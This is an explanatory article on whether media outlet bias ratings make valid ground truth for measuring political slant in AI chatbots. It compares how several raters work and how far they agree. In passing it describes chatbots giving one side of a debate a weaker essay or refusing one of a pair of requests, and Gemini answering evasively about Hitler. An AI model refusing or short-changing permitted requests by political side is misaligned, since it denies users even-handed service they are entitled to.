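# Validity problems in using media bias ratings as ground truth for AI slant

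## What is a political slant score measured against?

Claims that an AI chatbot leans left or right usually rely on a slant score. Slant is a systematic tilt of an AI system's output towards one political side, relative to a stated neutral point. Measuring it requires comparing the output with a reference, such as published ratings of news outlets, the key to a political quiz, the speeches of party politicians or the verdicts of a panel of readers. The meaning of the score depends on the reference.

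The choice of reference matters because the scores have practical uses. Journalists report them. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported OpenAI's own bias figures a few months after a presidential order against "woke" AI in government, and Fortune (2025) reported a similar claim by Anthropic alongside the Trump administration's campaign on the subject. Scores can also affect government purchasing. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), from the White House budget director, told US agencies that they may ask AI vendors for bias evaluation results. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a newer contract clause that lets the government run its own automated bias assessments.

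### One answer, three scores

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Congress should repeal the federal tax on inherited wealth, and gets this reply, with links to three news articles underneath:

> The federal estate tax applies only to large fortunes. Supporters say the estate tax limits inherited advantage. Opponents call it a death tax and argue that it can force heirs to sell a family farm or firm. The death tax also falls partly on savings from income the government has already taxed. On balance, repeal seems the better choice.

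The reply is fictional, and so are the outlet ratings and the quiz item in what follows. The phrase counts are real.

One way to score the reply is to look up the three linked outlets in a list of ratings. Suppose the list runs from −2 (left) to +2 (right), and two of the outlets are rated −1 and the other 0. The average is −0.67, which counts as leaning left. Each article gets its outlet's rating, so this method doesn't require reading the articles.

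In a quiz, the researcher instead shows the chatbot a statement, such as "Governments should tax large inheritances", and makes it pick one option from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A chatbot that answers consistently with the reply above would pick "disagree". If the key gives that option +1 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), the chatbot scores as leaning right. Real quizzes add up many such items. The Political Compass Test, one of two quizzes in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, has 62 statements and places the respondent on an economic and a social axis.

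The remaining method counts words. According to NBER's *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?* (2007), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, congressional Republicans in 2005 said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. "Death tax" therefore made up 88.8% of the Republican total and 15.2% of the Democratic one. The chatbot used each phrase twice, which makes 50%. On a scale with the Democratic share at −1 and the Republican share at +1, its position is

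−1 + 2 × (50 − 15.2) / (88.8 − 15.2) ≈ −0.05,

or almost exactly the middle. (The economists who collected the counts used about 1,000 phrases. Two are enough to show the principle.)

| Reference | Score of the reply | Question behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet ratings | −0.67, left | Whose reporting does the reply point to? |
| Quiz key | +1, right | Which position does the system take when it has to choose? |
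| Party speech | −0.05, centre | Whose politicians does the wording resemble? |

The three scores don't contradict each other, because a newspaper columnist can reach a conservative conclusion from articles in liberal papers while using both parties' terms. Each score can also change without the others. Linking to three conservative outlets instead would change the sign of the outlet score without changing a word of the reply. Replacing "death tax" with "estate tax" throughout would lower the vocabulary score to −1.41, more negative than the Democrats' average, but the reply would still recommend repeal. Averaging the three scores (+0.09) would not help, because one unit comes from somebody's labels for news organisations, another from a quiz-maker's key and the third from speeches in Congress.

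### What "slant" can mean

Part of the problem is that "slant" has several meanings. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, the study behind the phrase counts, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) trace the term to the linguist S. I. Hayakawa, who used it in 1942 to mean creating an impression by selectively including or omitting facts. They define it more broadly, as any difference in news content that would, other things being equal, increase a reader's support for one political side. AI developers have since made their own lists of what counts as slant. For chatbots, at least five meanings are worth distinguishing.

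The most obvious is the opinion a system expresses. In the fictional reply, this opinion is the last sentence, the only part relevant to the quiz item. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own instead of attributing them to others.

A system's choice of sources is separate from the opinions it expresses, since it can express none and still refer every reader to outlets on the same political side. OpenAI excluded web search behaviour from its evaluation, saying that separate systems handle retrieval and source selection. A good result on that evaluation is therefore not evidence about a system's citations, and a poor citation record would not contradict it.

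One aim in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is for the company's chatbot to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones where possible. The tax example shows how hard this can be. "Estate tax" is the name in the statute, but by the 2005 counts it was also the Democrats' term. Someone who takes legal usage as neutral and someone who takes the midpoint between the parties as neutral will disagree about whether it is neutral.

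Slant can also come from omission, which was Hayakawa's original concern. The reply doesn't mention the revenue the government would lose through repeal, and none of the three scores reflects this because there is no link, option or phrase to count. To detect an omission, somebody first has to decide what a complete answer contains, and on a contested issue that decision could itself be called slanted.

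Finally, a system may treat users' requests unequally. It might write a full essay for repealing a law and a weak one against it, or refuse one of the two requests. A single reply can't reveal this, so Anthropic's method uses pairs of requests from opposing sides of the same topic. In its example of a failure, the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other. OpenAI's list includes two other faults in how a system treats users: dismissing a user's viewpoint in political terms, and echoing it in a more extreme form.

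### The vocabulary of measurement

Social scientists have long distinguished a concept from the number that stands for it, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought many of their terms for this to computer science. A construct is the concept to be measured, such as political slant or socioeconomic status. A proxy is an observable quantity used in its place. For example, a researcher who uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status will rank a wealthy artist with low earnings too low. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual mistake "measurement by renaming", in which a researcher computes something convenient and then gives it the construct's name. Calling the −0.67 above "the chatbot's bias" would be an example.

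A reference is whatever the researcher compares the output with. It becomes ground truth when the researcher treats it as correct, so that any gap counts as an error or bias in the system being tested. If a program judges an article to be centrist and a researcher marks that as wrong because the outlet is labelled left, the label is the ground truth. The zero point is the point on the scale treated as centre or neutral. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), for example, classifies Reddit users as liberal-leaning if their comments average below 0 on a scale built from congressional speech, and as conservative-leaning if the average is above 0.

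Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A chatbot that answers "agree" one day and "disagree" the next has the same problem on a smaller scale. Averaging more measurements can help. If a person measures someone's height many times with an accurate ruler, the random errors cancel and the average approaches the true height. But if the ruler starts at the wrong mark, every measurement is off by the same amount, and averaging does not remove that error.

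Whether the number is right is a matter of validity, meaning the degree to which a score supports the interpretation placed on it. Jacobs and Wallach insist that this is always a question of degree, and they break it down into several kinds of evidence:

- Face validity is plausibility at first sight. A newspaper index that put a well-known conservative paper to the left of every liberal one would lack it.
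- Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct. A quiz that asks only about taxes and trade misses whatever a chatbot does with abortion or immigration.
- Convergent validity is agreement between different measures that are meant to capture the same construct, as when two organisations rate the same outlets independently and arrive at a similar order.
- Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not merely track something else. A slant score that rises whenever the subject is the armed forces may be tracking topic.
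- Predictive validity is success in forecasting behaviour outside the test. If a quiz places a chatbot on the economic right, its essays about public spending ought to lean the same way.

Convergent validity is the easiest kind of validity to overrate. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can create a false sense of security. In their example, scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend tend to agree with one another if they all use arrests as a proxy for crime, but they all miss crimes that led to no arrest. Two slant measures that miss the same kinds of slant would agree in the same way.

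Discriminant validity is a particular worry for scores that a computer derives from text. Many of these turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how far apart two documents lie. Li and colleagues show what goes into that distance even in the ideal case where the part of the embedding that reflects the construct, *c*, is cleanly separate from the part that reflects everything else, *z*:

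distance² = (difference in *c*)² + (difference in *z*)²

A large distance between two speeches may come from political disagreement or from a difference in topic, such as when one is about farming and the other about banks, and the distance alone does not show which.

### Why slant has no fixed points

Temperature is a construct too. Nobody sees the average kinetic energy of molecules; people see a column of mercury. In its simplest form, following *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), the link between the two is an equation: the reading equals the temperature times some weight, plus error. A practical thermometer needs one more term, a constant for where its maker put the zero:

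reading = *a* + *w* × temperature + error

To find *a* and *w*, the maker needs two situations in which the temperature is already known, called fixed points. NYU lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of the subject, define a fixed point as a phenomenon that always takes place at the same temperature and can therefore serve as a benchmark. Good fixed points were hard to find. Seventeenth-century candidates included the first night frost, the greatest heat of summer and congealing oil of aniseed.

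Thermometers can agree at reliable fixed points and still disagree at temperatures in between. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature* notes, thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all agree at 0 and 100 degrees, but when the mercury shows 50, the alcohol shows 44 and the water 26. Scientists needed a theory to choose between them. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that ideal-gas theory relates the behaviour of gases linearly to absolute temperature, which is a reason to trust gas thermometers more.

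Slant has no agreed zero comparable to the melting point of ice, because no text is accepted by everyone as exactly neutral. It also has no standard unit, since no theory establishes how far apart "left" and "lean left" should be. Possible substitutes for a zero include the midpoint between the two parties' speech, the views of the median voter and the average newspaper. All of these change from one election to the next and from one country to another, so an American midpoint has no special standing in France.

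Even a careful study may be unable to establish where political neutrality lies, because people disagree about what it means. One person takes it to mean equal space for both parties, another the balance of expert opinion, and no amount of data can determine which definition to prefer. Jacobs and Wallach describe the same problem with fairness, which they call an essentially contested construct because people hold different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is. As a result, disputes about fairness that seem to be about formulas are really about values. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andy Hall writes that on contested political issues "there is no ground truth", and that one can only compare outputs with one another.

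That applies only to contested political issues. Whether Congress passed a given tax law is a matter of record, and a chatbot that gets it wrong has made an error, whichever party benefits. Hall recalls that in February 2024 Google's Gemini, asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, replied that it was up to each individual. Accuracy has to be measured separately from slant, because a reply can be even-handed and still absurd, as this one was.

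Gentzkow and Shapiro write that one newspaper can fall to the left or right of another on the phrase index, which has no zero point, but that the notion that a paper is "less biased" has no meaning. The same is true of chatbots on any scale of this kind. A researcher can use the scale alone to say that one system is to the left of another, but has to choose a zero point and defend it before calling either system biased or neutral.

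## How are news outlets rated for bias?

An outlet rating is a left-right label or number for a whole news organisation, measured from a centre that the rater has chosen. Much of its appeal is that researchers can check whether a chatbot cites left-leaning sources by looking up the outlets, without having to define the centre themselves. But raters use quite different kinds of evidence: how biased articles seem to readers, how trained analysts score them, where an outlet falls on an editor's rubric, or who shares its links.

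### AllSides: how biased the content seems

AllSides, an American company that presents news stories from the left, centre and right side by side, gives each outlet a label and a number from −6 (left) to +6 (right). Scores from −0.99 to +0.99 are labelled Center, scores from 1 to 2.99 on either side are Lean Left or Lean Right, and scores further out are Left or Right. According to AllSides' *Media Bias*, the ratings normally cover only online text, so CNN's label doesn't apply to its television programmes. AllSides doesn't rate accuracy, because an outlet can be accurate and still biased.

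One of its main methods is the blind survey. The company removes the branding from an outlet's headlines and articles and asks members of the public, who have already placed themselves in one of five political groups, to rate their bias. It averages the ratings within each group and then across the groups, which matters because people tend to see outlets that share their views as centrist. Suppose the five groups, from Left to Right, give an outlet average ratings of −0.5, −1, −2, −3 and −4.5 (invented figures). The average across groups is −2.2, or Lean Left. If 80 of 100 participants came from the Left group and five from each of the others, a plain average of all 100 ratings would be about −0.9, and the outlet would count as Center.

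Balancing the groups does not make the participants typical Americans in other respects, because AllSides invites readers to sign up, and people who volunteer to rate media bias probably care about it more than most. The surveys are also small. The one in December 2024 had 761 participants, and AllSides (2025) reports 543 for a later one. Each covered five outlets. At that rate, rating the more than 2,400 sources on the list would take at least 480 surveys, so many labels must be based on something other than these surveys.

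AllSides often rates an outlet by editorial review. Six to nine reviewers from the left, centre and right look at the outlet's homepage, headlines, photos and articles, going back as far as six months, and discuss what they find. Each reviewer then gives the outlet a numerical bias rating, and the weighted average becomes the result unless everyone present agrees on a different number. In February, AllSides (2026) introduced a version without the discussion, in which six reviewers separately rate 15 headlines and seven articles drawn at random from several days of homepage content.

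The Bulwark was the first outlet to go through the new procedure, and its label moved from Lean Right to Left (−3.57). Conservative critics of Donald Trump founded the outlet, and the articles that reviewers marked as Left included one comparing his immigration policy with Nazism and one about him dozing off in cabinet meetings. The procedure leaves each reviewer to define "left-wing", and so to decide whether attacking a Republican president is enough or the outlet must also favour left-wing policies.

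Other AllSides ratings are based on less evidence. A single reviewer can assign an initial label after a general look at an outlet's content, and the company sometimes considers outside research. Visitors to the website can vote on whether they agree with a rating, but the votes are neither blind nor politically balanced, so they can only prompt a new review. AllSides publishes a confidence level with each rating, based on the methods used and how well their results agree. A researcher who copies only the labels cannot distinguish a rating based on one person's initial review from one based on blind ratings by hundreds of people.

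### Ad Fontes Media: how analysts score articles

Vanessa Otero, then a patent lawyer, drew the first Media Bias Chart as a hobby in 2016. Her company, Ad Fontes Media, now has about 40 analysts. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work.

Staff choose articles by prominence, such as their place on the homepage, and need at least 15 before they count a website as fully rated. Three analysts then meet on Zoom to score each article. One identifies as left-leaning, one as centrist and one as right-leaning. Each reads the article and scores it alone. If the scores are within eight points of one another, their average becomes the article's score. If not, the analysts explain their reasons and may change their scores. If they still disagree, the article goes to a second panel.

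Every article gets two scores. Bias runs from −42 (left) to +42 (right) and reflects the positions an article advocates, its language about issues and opponents, and its choice or omission of topics. Reliability runs from 0 to 64 and reflects truthfulness, the mix of fact, analysis and opinion, and whether the headline matches the story. Otero and colleagues call these numbers "somewhat arbitrary". They also describe nine bias categories of 12 points each, which would require 108 points, but the bias scale spans only 84.

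Two scales make it possible to distinguish a careful conservative magazine from a careless one. But the company partly mixes them again when it combines article scores into an outlet score, because unreliable and strongly biased articles count for more. If ten of an outlet's 15 articles score 0 and five score −18, the plain average is −6. The published score would be further left, by an amount outsiders can't calculate because the company keeps the formula secret. Otero and colleagues argue that a source that often misleads shouldn't get credit for the stories that don't. That is sensible for a consumer guide, but it means the bias score partly tracks quality. The weighting also gives opinion pieces extra influence. The company says The New York Times leans left and The Wall Street Journal leans right largely because of their opinion sections.

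A score near zero is ambiguous too. The content may be factual reporting, advocacy of centrist positions, a mix of partisan views from both sides, or nonpolitical material. In an Ad Fontes analysis that Poynter (2023) published, the podcast "The Joe Rogan Experience" scored near the centre because its strongly left-leaning and strongly right-leaning episodes cancelled out. Its bias score was slightly closer to zero than The Wall Street Journal's, although the newspaper scored far higher on reliability.

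Analysts' scores differ by a standard deviation of about three points on an 84-point scale. This is close agreement, but some of it may come from the procedure, because analysts can see one another's scores and adjust their own. The company classifies analysts as left, centre or right using how they identify themselves, a questionnaire on 23 topics, their colleagues' opinions, and public quizzes including the Political Compass. Researchers also give the Political Compass to chatbots. Because it plays a small part in deciding who rates the news, the quiz and the news ratings are not wholly independent references.

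Agreement between trained analysts is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't establish that the chart measures slant. Ad Fontes Media's *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) acknowledges that all the scores depend on the assumption that the chart's categories are a valid way to rate news.

### Media Bias/Fact Check: a weighted rubric

Dave Van Zandt founded the website Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) in 2015, and it now lists more than 11,000 ratings. Under the rules in Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, a reviewer has to look at a minimum of 10 headlines and five full stories. The source then gets a score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) on four scales, which MBFC combines as follows:

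bias = 0.35 × economic system + 0.35 × social values + 0.15 × news balance + 0.15 × editorial bias

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) scores outlets on four scales. The economic scale runs from communism to radical laissez-faire capitalism, and the social scale from strong progressive liberalism to strong traditional conservatism. News balance concerns how fairly news reporting treats all sides, and editorial bias covers opinion pieces and loaded language. In MBFC's own example, a source scores −2.5, −7.5, −5 and 0 on the four scales, for a weighted total of −4.25 (MBFC gets −4.26 because it rounds each weighted score before adding). This places the source in Left-Center, which covers −2.0 to −4.9. Scores from −1.9 to +1.9 count as Least Biased, while Left begins at −5 and Right at +5.

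With these weights, 70% of the score depends on the economic and social positions that a source promotes. Suppose a site held centrist positions on both and ran neutral editorials, but its news stories exclusively promoted left-leaning perspectives. It would score −10 on news balance and 0 on everything else, for a total of −1.5, and MBFC would label it Least Biased. Such a site is unlikely to exist, since news that one-sided would probably affect the social score as well. Still, the example shows that the rubric mainly measures ideology, so the total is of limited use to a researcher studying slanted reporting.

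### DomainDemo: who shares the links

An audience-based score infers an outlet's position from the politics of the people who read or share it. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, built one from more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts that they matched to US voter records by name and location. They recorded which websites these users linked to between May 2011 and April 2022. The firm that supplied the voter records also estimates how likely each person is to vote Democratic. The researchers counted people above 65% as Democrats and those below 35% as Republicans, and left out everyone in between. A website's score is

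(*r* − *d*) / (*r* + *d*)

where *r* is the share of the panel's Republicans who ever linked to the site and *d* is the share of its Democrats. The result is −1 if only Democrats shared the site and +1 if only Republicans did. CNN scores −0.132, which means that Republicans in the panel were about 77% as likely as Democrats to have shared it.

This method needs no panel of judges, and it covers 129,127 websites, many times more than any of the agencies. But people sometimes share links they disagree with. Yang and colleagues count posts that quote another post containing a link, so someone who quotes a post linking to a CNN story to mock the story still counts as sharing CNN.

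Geography also complicates the scores. The local news site news9.com, from Oklahoma City, scores +0.297, and wickedlocal.com, from the Boston area, scores −0.387. Both are further from zero than CNN. This is probably because Oklahoma has many Republicans and Massachusetts many Democrats, which would affect the scores regardless of what the two sites publish. Yang and colleagues say that the score does not evaluate content, but they cite earlier research that found audience and content were closely related.

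The scale's zero point also depends on the choice of baseline. Democrats in the panel shared an average of 74.9 different websites each, and Republicans 54.5. A site that received the same fraction of each party's sharing would therefore score (54.5 − 74.9) / (54.5 + 74.9), or about −0.16, which is slightly further to the Democratic side than CNN's score. So CNN's audience leans left if the baseline is the number of people in each party, but not if it is the amount of sharing they do.

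### Where each rating puts the centre

| Rating | What it rates | Smallest basis for a rating | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides | Bias that readers and reviewers perceive | One reviewer's general assessment | Judgements from left, centre and right average out to no tilt |
| Ad Fontes Media | Analysts' scores of articles | 15 articles | Content is balanced, centrist, plainly factual or not political |
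| Media Bias/Fact Check | Mostly the economic and social positions a source promotes | 10 headlines and five stories | Scores on four scales cancel out |
| DomainDemo | The party of people who share links | 50 Twitter users | Equal shares of Democrats and Republicans link to the site |

Zero is not the average outlet's rating on any of these scales. Media Bias/Fact Check's (MBFC's) *About This Data* reports a mean rating of +1.0, which it attributes to users submitting more right-leaning sites and to growth in the number of such sites. A chatbot that picked its citations at random from MBFC's list would therefore score right of centre even though it had no preference.

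All four scales define zero by American standards, or did when they were created. AllSides aims for the average judgement of Americans, and DomainDemo uses American voters. Media Bias/Fact Check acknowledges that its scale mainly suits the United States and that "liberal" can mean something different elsewhere. Ad Fontes defines its bias categories by the current positions of US elected officials. The border between "strong" and "hyper-partisan", for example, follows the median leaders of each major party. If those leaders' positions shift, an outlet can end up in a different category even if its editorial line hasn't changed.

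Since March 2025, Ad Fontes has rated foreign outlets that cover their own country's affairs against that country's politics. This is fairer to a German newspaper, but a score of −10 no longer refers to the same policies in Germany as in the United States. A study that pools scores from both countries therefore combines scales with different zero points.

### Revisions

Ratings also change over time. AllSides moved CNN's online news from Center to Lean Left and then to Left between 2017 and 2022, and Fox News from Right to Lean Right and back. More recently, it moved the Associated Press and The Guardian from Lean Left to Left, and CNBC from Center to Lean Left. It also split RealClearPolitics's rating in two, with Center for the articles the site collects from elsewhere and Lean Right for its own.

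A new label may mean that the outlet changed, that American politics changed around it, or that the rater changed its method. The Bulwark's label changed at the same time as the rating method, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the method. A small change in score can also change a label. AllSides has given Reuters, with a score of −0.8, as an example of a borderline case. A shift of 0.2 would have changed its label and the result of any study that counts labels.

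The raters handle aging data differently. Ad Fontes has begun phasing out article scores more than five years old. DomainDemo's data stop in April 2022, before Twitter became X, and its makers doubt that anyone could repeat the work. MBFC adopted its current rubric on January 1, 2025, and applies it to new sources and to old ones as they come up for review. Its list may therefore mix ratings from two methods, so a researcher needs to know the date of each rating as well as the download date.

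### Owners and customers

AllSides is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. In November 2023 it had 28 owners, and its three co-founders, who describe themselves as Lean Right, Center and Left, held majority control. It has since raised money from the public. *Bias Busters* (2025), from the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that co-founder John Gable has put millions into the company and that most revenue now comes from services for clients such as Newsweek, the Associated Press and Axel Springer, the owner of Politico. AllSides rates, or might rate, these clients' publications. It moved the Associated Press to Left, which is hard to see as favouring a client, but one case can't show whether client revenue affects other ratings.

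Ad Fontes Media, also a public benefit corporation, sells to publishers, marketers and social media companies, among others. Its *Stakeholder Statement* acknowledges that a conflict of interest could arise if the company felt an incentive to rate a source higher or lower because of who was paying. Van Zandt is the sole owner of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). Its *Funding* page, last updated in 2023, attributes 65% of income to memberships, 35% to advertising and 5% to donations, which adds up to 105%. MBFC now also sells data licences.

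Ratings also differ in how easily people can access them, which affects whether others can check a study that uses them. Ad Fontes Media charges for its full data, according to its *Methodology*. AllSides allows free use for research, and DomainDemo's scores for websites are public.

### The case against Media Bias/Fact Check

In July 2026, five researchers at the University of Vermont asked academics to stop using MBFC altogether (Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman et al., 2026, *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*). To find out how widely scholars rely on it, they started with the papers returned by a database search for its name. They followed the citations to and from each paper, scanned the texts they could obtain for mentions of MBFC, and repeated the process with every new paper that mentioned it. They found MBFC in 372 of 10,642 papers (3.5%), and in 263 of the 4,051 papers containing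 the word "misinformation".

These are counts of mentions, and some of the papers may only list MBFC as a resource. The percentages don't describe any defined field, because the sample was expanded from papers that mention MBFC and favoured highly cited work. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues think the true figure is higher, since they could not read many of the papers. Some of the uses are consequential. Of the 32 papers in the group with at least 50 citations, eight develop methods for detecting misinformation, so MBFC's judgements can become the ground truth used to train software.

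The Vermont group also found that scholars often misdescribe MBFC. Of the 372 papers, 42 contain the phrase "fact-checking organization", often to describe MBFC. Yet according to MBFC's own About page, as the group quotes it, Van Zandt was the sole owner, made all final editorial decisions and was not a journalist. A disclaimer called the methodology "not a tested scientific method". The misdescription persists in *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024), whose current version uses ratings retrieved in July 2026. It attributes both MBFC's and Ad Fontes' scores to independent panels of analysts, which is a fair description only of Ad Fontes.

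Several of the objections concern the rubric itself. MBFC gives no reason for the 35% and 15% weights or for the uneven width of its categories. Many researchers get the ratings from its data feed, which contains only labels. (The image study just mentioned found an MBFC score of 8.0 for Fox News, though none for Esquire, so Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that users never see the underlying numbers.) The labels also include "pro-science", "questionable", "satire" and "conspiracy-pseudoscience", which are not positions between left and right, so a researcher who needs a left-right score for a "questionable" site has to drop it or guess. Bias also affects MBFC's other ratings. One-sidedness makes up 10% of the score for factual reporting, and a Least Biased label earns points towards "credibility", which makes a centrist outlet more credible by definition.

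The 2025 change of rubric is a serious problem for comparing studies. Under the earlier method, the reviewer averaged four scores, for biased wording, sourcing, story choice and political affiliation. CNN got 4, 4, 9 and 5, for an average of 5.5, which counted as moderate left bias. None of the four scores covered economic systems, which now make up 35% of the total. Most of the papers the group found predate the change, and none mentions it. If the new rubric changed the ratings, older and newer studies measured different things, and if it didn't, it is unclear what the rubric contributes to the ratings.

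The group's examples are weaker than its general argument. One is Arab News, which MBFC treats as Saudi propaganda and rates Right-Center. The group expects a score on the left because the economic scale puts government ownership there, and Saudi Arabia gets about 40% of its GDP from oil that a state company extracts. But the rubric rates what a source promotes, not how its country's economy works, and a conservative score on social values could outweigh the economic one. A stronger objection is that MBFC's page on Arab News doesn't mention the economic scale, so readers can't check how it affected the rating.

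The other example, the Huffington Post, is weaker. It has the leftmost label in the data although it doesn't advocate full government ownership of industry, but that label begins at −5, which a site can reach without being communist. The group has a stronger case with an outlet that championed Mussolini's state-directed economy. With −10 for economics and +10 for everything else, it would score −3.5 + 6.5 = +3.0, or Right-Center, the same label as a mildly conservative newspaper.

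MBFC has responded to its critics without naming them. Its page *About Media Bias / Fact Check*, updated on July 27, 2026, describes a team of named researchers, volunteers and paid contractors, with Van Zandt making the final decisions. It asks researchers not to call MBFC a conventional fact-checking organisation and denies that the ratings are "unquestionable scientific ground truth". It also argues that people should judge a rater by its methods, evidence, consistency and record, and not only by its owner's credentials or identity. In August, MBFC published a methodology page whose economic definitions differ from those the Vermont group quoted. Communism, previously defined as full government ownership, now means common ownership and a classless economy, so the Mussolini example no longer fits. Both pages cite the count of 372 papers as evidence that MBFC is widely used.

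The reply corrects the impression that Van Zandt works alone, but the measurement problem largely remains because helpers who gather evidence for one decision-maker are not independent raters. MBFC's description of its method includes no figure for how often two reviewers working separately would reach the same score, so outsiders cannot judge its reliability.

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues also make a political argument. They trace the idea of a "liberal media" to a decades-long conservative campaign against the press, and conclude that MBFC turns "hegemony" into data, by which they mean ideas that a ruling class has made into common sense. The project began with *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) on The Luddite, a blog that describes itself as anticapitalist. The points about weights, labels and rubrics don't depend on the political argument, and anyone can check them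 against MBFC's own pages. A sloppy rubric is also not evidence for a theory of the American press, and the history of an idea doesn't determine whether a particular rating is wrong. If the political argument is right, it applies equally to AllSides and Ad Fontes, however careful their procedures, because the group believes no neutral dataset of this kind can exist.

The University of North Carolina's *Methods and Data* justifies using MBFC by pointing out that NewsGuard, another rating company, gives the site 100 out of 100. But NewsGuard rates the credibility of websites, and a credible website can still have a poor left-right scale. A better defence is that MBFC's ratings closely match those of other raters. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues accept that the ratings match, but answer that raters who share the same assumptions would agree whether or not they were right.

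## Do the ratings agree, and does the choice matter?

Raters mostly agree on how to order outlets from left to right. They agree less on where the centre is, which determines whether a chatbot's sources count as left-leaning or right-leaning.

The usual summary of agreement is a correlation. It is 1 if two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their rank order.

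### How closely the ratings match

In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) studied how chatbots respond to users who support or oppose various news outlets. He took each outlet's left-right score from Ad Fontes Media and checked the scores against AllSides' labels, converted to numbers from −2 to +2. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.81 across roughly 75 outlets, a count estimated from the number of chatbot responses in the analysis.

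Even so, AllSides put three outlets (Daily Signal, Mic and Newsmax) right of centre, while the Ad Fontes data put them left of it. Peterson agrees with AllSides on Daily Signal and Newsmax and with Ad Fontes on Mic, which a trade publication called progressive in 2018. Part of the conflict may come from the data, since Peterson used a 2019 set of Ad Fontes scores that someone had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. By July 2026, Ad Fontes scored Newsmax at +13.32, or right of centre, according to *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence*. Either Ad Fontes revised its rating considerably or the older copy contains an error.

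The image study also compared the ratings with scores from two research assistants, who read 120 articles about climate change, 15 from each of eight outlets, and scored them from −5 (left) to +5 (right). The outlets' average scores correlated at 0.92 with Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) on seven outlets and at 0.95 with Ad Fontes on all eight. The assistants saw only the text, not the outlet's name, so they couldn't simply repeat its reputation. That makes the agreement more convincing than a match between two agencies that know whose work they are rating. But seven or eight outlets are very few, and the researchers chose half of them from the left and half from the right. None of the seven has an MBFC score between CNN's −3.6 and Newsmax's +7.8.

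Yang and colleagues used Spearman correlations to compare the scores in DomainDemo, their dataset based on who shares links on Twitter, with seven other sets of scores.

| Compared with DomainDemo | Websites in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook audience scores (2015) | 398 | 0.94 |
| Twitter news-sharing scores (2025) | 179 | 0.93 |
| Facebook audience scores (2023) | 2,480 | 0.92 |
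| MBFC | 2,986 | 0.77 |
| AllSides | 189 | 0.74 |
| AllSides community ratings | 189 | 0.61 |
| Ratings by paid online workers | 358 | 0.49 |

Scores that researchers derive from social media behaviour agree closely with one another and less closely with ratings of the outlets themselves. Noise in the Twitter data is unlikely to explain the gap, because when Yang and colleagues recalculated their scores from party registration instead of estimated party, the two versions correlated at 0.92. They conclude that their scores measure something different from what the agencies rate. A rank correlation of 0.74 means that one ranking accounts for about 55% of the variation in the other. That much agreement is useful for sorting a long list of websites, but the rankings can still differ considerably on individual sites.

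Raters may also disagree because they define bias differently. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 60 articles under 24 definitions covering four types of bias. For political bias, changing the concept behind the definition moved the average rating by up to about 0.9 points on a six-point scale, roughly four times the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. The ratings measured how biased each article was, not the direction of its bias.

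### Agreement on quality is something else

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares six sources of news quality ratings, though it is easy to misread as support for left-right ratings. The sources include Ad Fontes, MBFC, NewsGuard and a group of professional fact-checkers, and the Pearson correlations between pairs range from 0.32 to 0.86. The researchers then filled in missing ratings statistically and combined the ratings into a single score for each of 11,520 websites. That score captures 68% of the variation in the completed data.

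The raters here agree about quality, meaning whether a website is accurate, credible and open about its practices. Political lean is a different construct. A careful conservative newspaper and a careful liberal one should get similar quality scores and opposite left-right scores, and two raters could agree on a newspaper's quality but disagree on its lean. The study therefore provides no evidence of convergent validity for a left-right scale.

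In practice, measures of quality partly reflect lean, because some of the ratings that Lin and colleagues combined, such as MBFC's credibility rating, score less biased outlets higher. The researchers also acknowledge that a bias common to all the sources would remain in the combined score.

### What a correlation leaves out

A few extreme outlets can produce a high correlation on their own. Suppose two raters use a scale from −10 to +10 and score four mainstream outlets as follows:

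- Rater 1 gives −1, −1, +1 and +1.
- Rater 2 gives −1, +1, −1 and +1.

The correlation is 0, so the two raters' scores for these four outlets have no linear relationship. Adding a far-left site that both raters put at −8 and a far-right site that both put at +8 raises the correlation to 0.97, although the raters disagree about the mainstream outlets as much as before. If a chatbot cites mainstream outlets almost exclusively, the raters' agreement about conspiracy sites and party organs has almost no effect on its score.

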